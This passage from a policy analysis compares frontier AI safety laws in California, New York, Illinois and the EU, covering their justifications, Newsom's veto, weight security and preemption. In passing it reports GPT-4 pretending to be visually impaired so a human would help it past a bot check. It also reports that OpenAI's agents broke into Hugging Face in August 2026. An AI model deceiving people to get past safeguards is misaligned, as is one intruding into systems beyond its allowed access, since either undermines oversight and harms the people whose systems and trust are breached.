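| Criminals and insiders (SL3) | By the Code, for its signatories; the state laws require only what a company promises | In part by Anthropic; by xAI for attackers outside the company; by Google DeepMind for some models | Apparently not |
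| Most state operations (SL4) | By the Code, if the provider expects such attacks | By Google DeepMind, as a recommendation for models that could automate AI research | Apparently not |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states (SL5) | Not explicitly | By none | Apparently not |

The yearly audits in Illinois could begin to fill the last column in 2028, but auditors will not have to test whether a capable attacker could get past a company's defenses. A company that promises protection only against criminals can pass the audit with no defense against attacks by a government.

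## How legislatures have justified these rules

A California statute can open with findings that explain the reasons for it, committee staff analyze each bill before a vote, and the governor often explains a signature or veto in a message to the legislature. The EU gives its reasons in recitals at the start of a law. In these documents, lawmakers justify compute thresholds and disclosure duties mainly as ways to prevent catastrophes, gather evidence for later laws, make companies' disclosures more consistent, spare small companies and protect national security. The final provisions do not always match these reasons, partly because legislators narrowed the provisions to win over opponents.

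### Preventing catastrophes

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, gives the fullest case for regulating AI before it causes harm. In June 2024, the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe, but it quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Legislatures work slowly, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and powerful models spread quickly once they exist.

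By September 2025, the committee could cite experiments in its analysis of the later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In one, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. In another test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would help it past a check meant to block bots.

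None of these experiments caused harm, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about deceptive AI. The experiments also fit the threshold poorly. The drug-design system was a specialized model, which SB 53 does not cover. The MIT exercise and the GPT-4 test date from 2023, when no developer had reported a model above 10^26 operations. The experiments support the threshold only if larger models are even more dangerous, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

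Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether to let large AI models make this easier. SB 53 follows that reasoning fairly closely. The governor's working group had advised lawmakers to consider what risk a model adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines, and the law excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere.

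The EU's lawmakers considered a wider range of harms. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions major accidents, help with weapons and models that copy themselves, but also damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

The goal of preventing catastrophes explains which risks SB 53 covers better than it explains what developers must do about them. The law does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. In the law's last finding, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature said it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

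### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom accepted the purpose of SB 1047 but rejected its method. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) told the state senate that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly to selecting models by size and cost. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. For example, if people believed that California had dealt with dangerous AI, they might pay less attention to a small model trained on data about pathogens.

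Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced the same strict standards when summarizing an email as when helping to run a power station. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing and that could change with the technology.

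Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued against regulating uses instead of development. If a developer builds a system unsafely, he argued, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system itself does. His argument is strongest for open-weight models.

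The version of the bill that the Assembly committee proposed would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A cheap, specialized model would therefore have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was, so Newsom was right about the gap. But that gap is a reason to pass a second law for small models, not evidence that rules for large ones are useless. His argument depends on the public mistaking partial protection for complete protection, and he offered no evidence that it would.

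### What SB 53 changed and what it kept

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose report became the basis for SB 53. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
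| Central duty | Take reasonable measures against critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Operators of computing clusters | Must assess whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offense | $1 million per violation |

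For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. Both bills included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers and start-ups access to the kind of computing power that large developers have.

SB 53 still selects models by size, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most, and adds a test based on the size of the company. Small, specialized models fall outside SB 53, as they would have under SB 1047. The new law is also harder to adapt, since only the legislature can change the threshold.

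Less depends on the threshold in SB 53 than in SB 1047. A model that SB 1047 missed would have escaped a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, while a model that SB 53 misses escapes mainly a duty to disclose. The legislature also conceded in its findings that smaller models might need further legislation. Newsom's objection is therefore weaker against SB 53. However, he came close to offering the kind of reassurance he had warned about a year earlier when he told senators, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), that the law would give Californians "greater confidence" that companies develop and deploy frontier models responsibly.

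The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that the bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May and the Assembly 45 to 7 on 12 September. The Senate's May vote is weak evidence of support for the final text, because legislators rewrote much of the bill in early September.

### Evidence for later laws

Supporters of SB 53 described its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from the working group's report. In a letter that the California Senate Rules Committee reproduced, a coalition of advocacy groups argued that evidence of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing, so the law should help collect more. The Assembly committee repeated the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else.

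Several provisions serve this purpose, including the transparency reports, the confidential summaries of risks from internal use and the protection of whistleblowers. Incident reporting serves it less well. In its findings, the legislature said that timely reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that "may pose a threat to the public". But developers must report most kinds of incident only after someone has been hurt. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some categories to events that actually cause harm.

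Other concessions removed ways to check what companies say. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030 and protected contractors who reported problems. Outside testers and auditors are among the people best placed to verify a developer's claims, and the committee noted that they lost this protection when legislators removed contractors from the bill.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification because the state has little capacity of its own to check compliance. The California Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and enforce the law, and said it could not do this work without additional funding.

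### A common minimum for disclosure

The legislature also found that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Assembly committee added that differences between companies' reports could make some models look safer than they were.

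SB 53 makes reporting mandatory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law turned voluntary commitments into "concrete duties and penalties for violations". But each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds, so the law does little to make the reports standardized or objective.

Competition is a better argument for a legal minimum. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that without the bill, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A company that publishes a worrying test result may lose customers to competitors that publish nothing. Requiring all of them to disclose reduces this disadvantage, although a company that writes a vague summary can still look better than one that describes its results in detail.

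In New York, the argument about clear standards led to a less demanding law. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, said the RAISE Act would set "a new floor for AI safety" by requiring protocols for severe risks, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace almost all of the bill's text with that of SB 53, and legislators then bargained for stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

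In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She said the amended version would require frameworks with "standardized criteria". The objection has some force, because a company that must take reasonable precautions may not know what is reasonable until a court decides. The new text makes the law easier to comply with by listing the subjects a framework must address, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be.

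The agreement broadened the bill's definition of critical harm but reduced its maximum penalties. The original definition required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an alert by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York then adopted California's definition, which starts at just over 50 casualties. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Under Hochul's memorandum, a developer that reports an incident with a model modified by another company may explain the limits of what it knows.

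Illinois's House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, so little opposition remained, but the vote doesn't show which argument persuaded members. Legislators reused California's reasons in a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Its findings repeat most of SB 53's almost word for word, but mention agriculture instead of wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

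### Sparing smaller companies

California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A high compute threshold serves this purpose well and also limits the government's work. The Assembly committee that analyzed SB 1047 noted that models at 10^26 operations might prove harmless, in which case the state might have to raise the threshold to avoid overwhelming the office that reviewed them.

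The revenue test is harder to justify. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model, and quoted the working group's warning about thresholds based on developer size. They overstated how much the bill left out, since frontier developers with low revenue still have some duties. But those developers do not have to assess catastrophic risk, even though their models may be as dangerous as a large company's.

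The case for the revenue test rests on the cost of compliance. This is reasonable for a university or start-up that gets cheap access to chips, but less convincing for a company with, say, $300 million in revenue. If such a company can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, it can probably afford to write a framework. Legislators originally set the revenue test at $100 million. The committee's 2025 analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the concessions to opponents, but does not explain why legislators chose that figure.

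### National security and the missing case for weight security

The federal government gave the clearest national security reasons. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The stated purpose of the reports was to ensure that safe and reliable AI was available, including for national defense and critical infrastructure. That purpose fits a duty to tell the government who holds a model's weights and how the holders protect them.

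Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act also gives a reason for protecting weights. It addresses model theft and leaks, and directly supports the Act's duty to provide adequate cybersecurity.

The states said much less. SB 53's findings don't mention the theft of model weights. The finding on catastrophic risk mentions hacking, but it refers to attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI companies. The Assembly committee listed weight security among the subjects of a framework without explaining why developers should describe their security instead of meeting a minimum standard. The coalition supporting the bill wrote only that the bill's cybersecurity requirement reflected a working group recommendation. In his signing message, Newsom mentioned cybersecurity and national security in connection with California's response to incidents, and said that meaningful oversight of national security matters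 involved working jointly with the federal government.

Legislators had stronger wording available in SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection. The June 2024 version of that bill would also have required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly treated any theft of frontier model weights as a critical safety incident. The enacted laws cover theft only if it has led to a death or injury. In California, this condition matches the amendment that limited certain incidents to those causing harm, but the committee did not discuss stolen weights separately.

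Legislators could have given several good reasons for not prescribing a detailed list of security measures. Such a list would soon be out of date, a published description of a company's defenses could help an attacker, and a state government may lack the information to judge what foreign spies can do. The trade groups raised a related concern that criminals and foreign governments might target the reports companies send to California's emergency office. These arguments support redactions and flexible rules, but they do not explain why the states left out a general duty to provide reasonable protection, which would have required neither a list nor a public description of a company's defenses.

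### Why AI companies came to support these laws

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that the bill would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed, so compliance would require few changes. It favored disclosure over what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. It would have preferred a federal law but did not expect AI development to wait for Congress. After the signing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark again praised the law for avoiding such mandates, according to The Hill.

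OpenAI took longer to support state legislation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, opposed California's approach, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would create "friction, duplication, and missed opportunities". In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. By then, three states had adopted similar laws, so state rules were less of a patchwork, and the intrusion had made stricter rules more likely with or without OpenAI's support.

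Critics suspect that the companies supported the laws because they had become weak. Route Fifty describes SB 53 as a weaker law that changed significantly "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". New York's sponsors complained that large technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. The Assembly committee's long list of concessions supports the claim that opponents won major changes. But the list does not show which company asked for which change, and Anthropic supported the bill.

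Some critics also suspect that large companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. The trade group Chamber of Progress made this argument against SB 1047, saying the bill would entrench the largest developers and lead to fewer new models. The argument is weaker against SB 53, which puts fewer duties on a new competitor with low revenue than on Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Burden and competitiveness

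Opponents of SB 53 also objected to the burden it would place on developers. The three trade groups wrote that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and said that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. Chamber of Progress argued that companies would have to plan for speculative misuse instead of demonstrable harm, and that developers might move their work out of California.

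The law addresses some of these complaints. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. Developers can amend their incident reports. A company would probably gain little by moving its offices out of California, since the law's definition of a frontier developer is not limited to companies based there.

The complaint about modified models is stronger. The trade groups wanted the law to state that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially changed. When the Assembly committee considered the same problem in SB 1047, it cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior with about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as many. A developer may be unable to guarantee that its model will stay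 safe after such a small modification. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by requiring the developer to follow its own framework rather than guarantee the result.

Neither supporters nor opponents of California's SB 53 had good figures for its economic effects. The California Senate Rules Committee estimated the law's cost to the state but not to companies. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to boost innovation and build public trust, effects that nobody could yet have measured.

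### Compelled speech and interstate commerce

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. According to DWT, the federal government may argue that New York's disclosure and framework requirements compel developers to adopt the state's "ideological" safety standards.

The outcome of a legal challenge would depend largely on whether the court sees the disclosures as facts or opinions. US courts usually let governments require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own product, as on a food label, but they are stricter about statements on disputed matters. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is just as disputed. The state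 could reply that a test result is a fact about a product, and that each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. The lack of fixed standards makes these laws easier to defend as disclosure rules, though it also makes them less effective at ensuring safety.

Critics can also argue that these laws violate the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that prevents states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. A developer cannot train a separate model for New York, they can say, so the state's rules effectively govern how the developer manages its model everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats California and out-of-state companies alike, and a developer can use much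 the same published documents in all three states. SB 1047 would have been more exposed to this challenge because it would have regulated training itself.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either argument in a case about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, but a president cannot do so by executive order. In his order of 11 December 2025, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace what he described as 50 discordant state ones. DWT warned that besides challenging state laws in court, the government might withhold federal funding to pressure states. In March 2026, the White House used a legislative framework to ask Congress to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt to write such a national standard for frontier developers.

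Supporters of preemption have a good point about duplication. The three states set different deadlines for incident reports, and only Illinois requires audits. A single federal law could remove these differences, but if it overrode the state laws without requiring similar disclosures, the public would have less information than it has now.

State officials have tried to weaken the case for preemption by making their laws more similar. MultiState (2025), a government affairs firm, predicted that aligning New York's and California's laws more closely would help the two states respond to criticism that state laws form a patchwork. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's changes for the same reason. Newsom said that if Congress adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California should align its rules with them so that companies did not face conflicting requirements.

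California's legislature accepted part of the patchwork argument. One of the changes it made to satisfy opponents barred the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.
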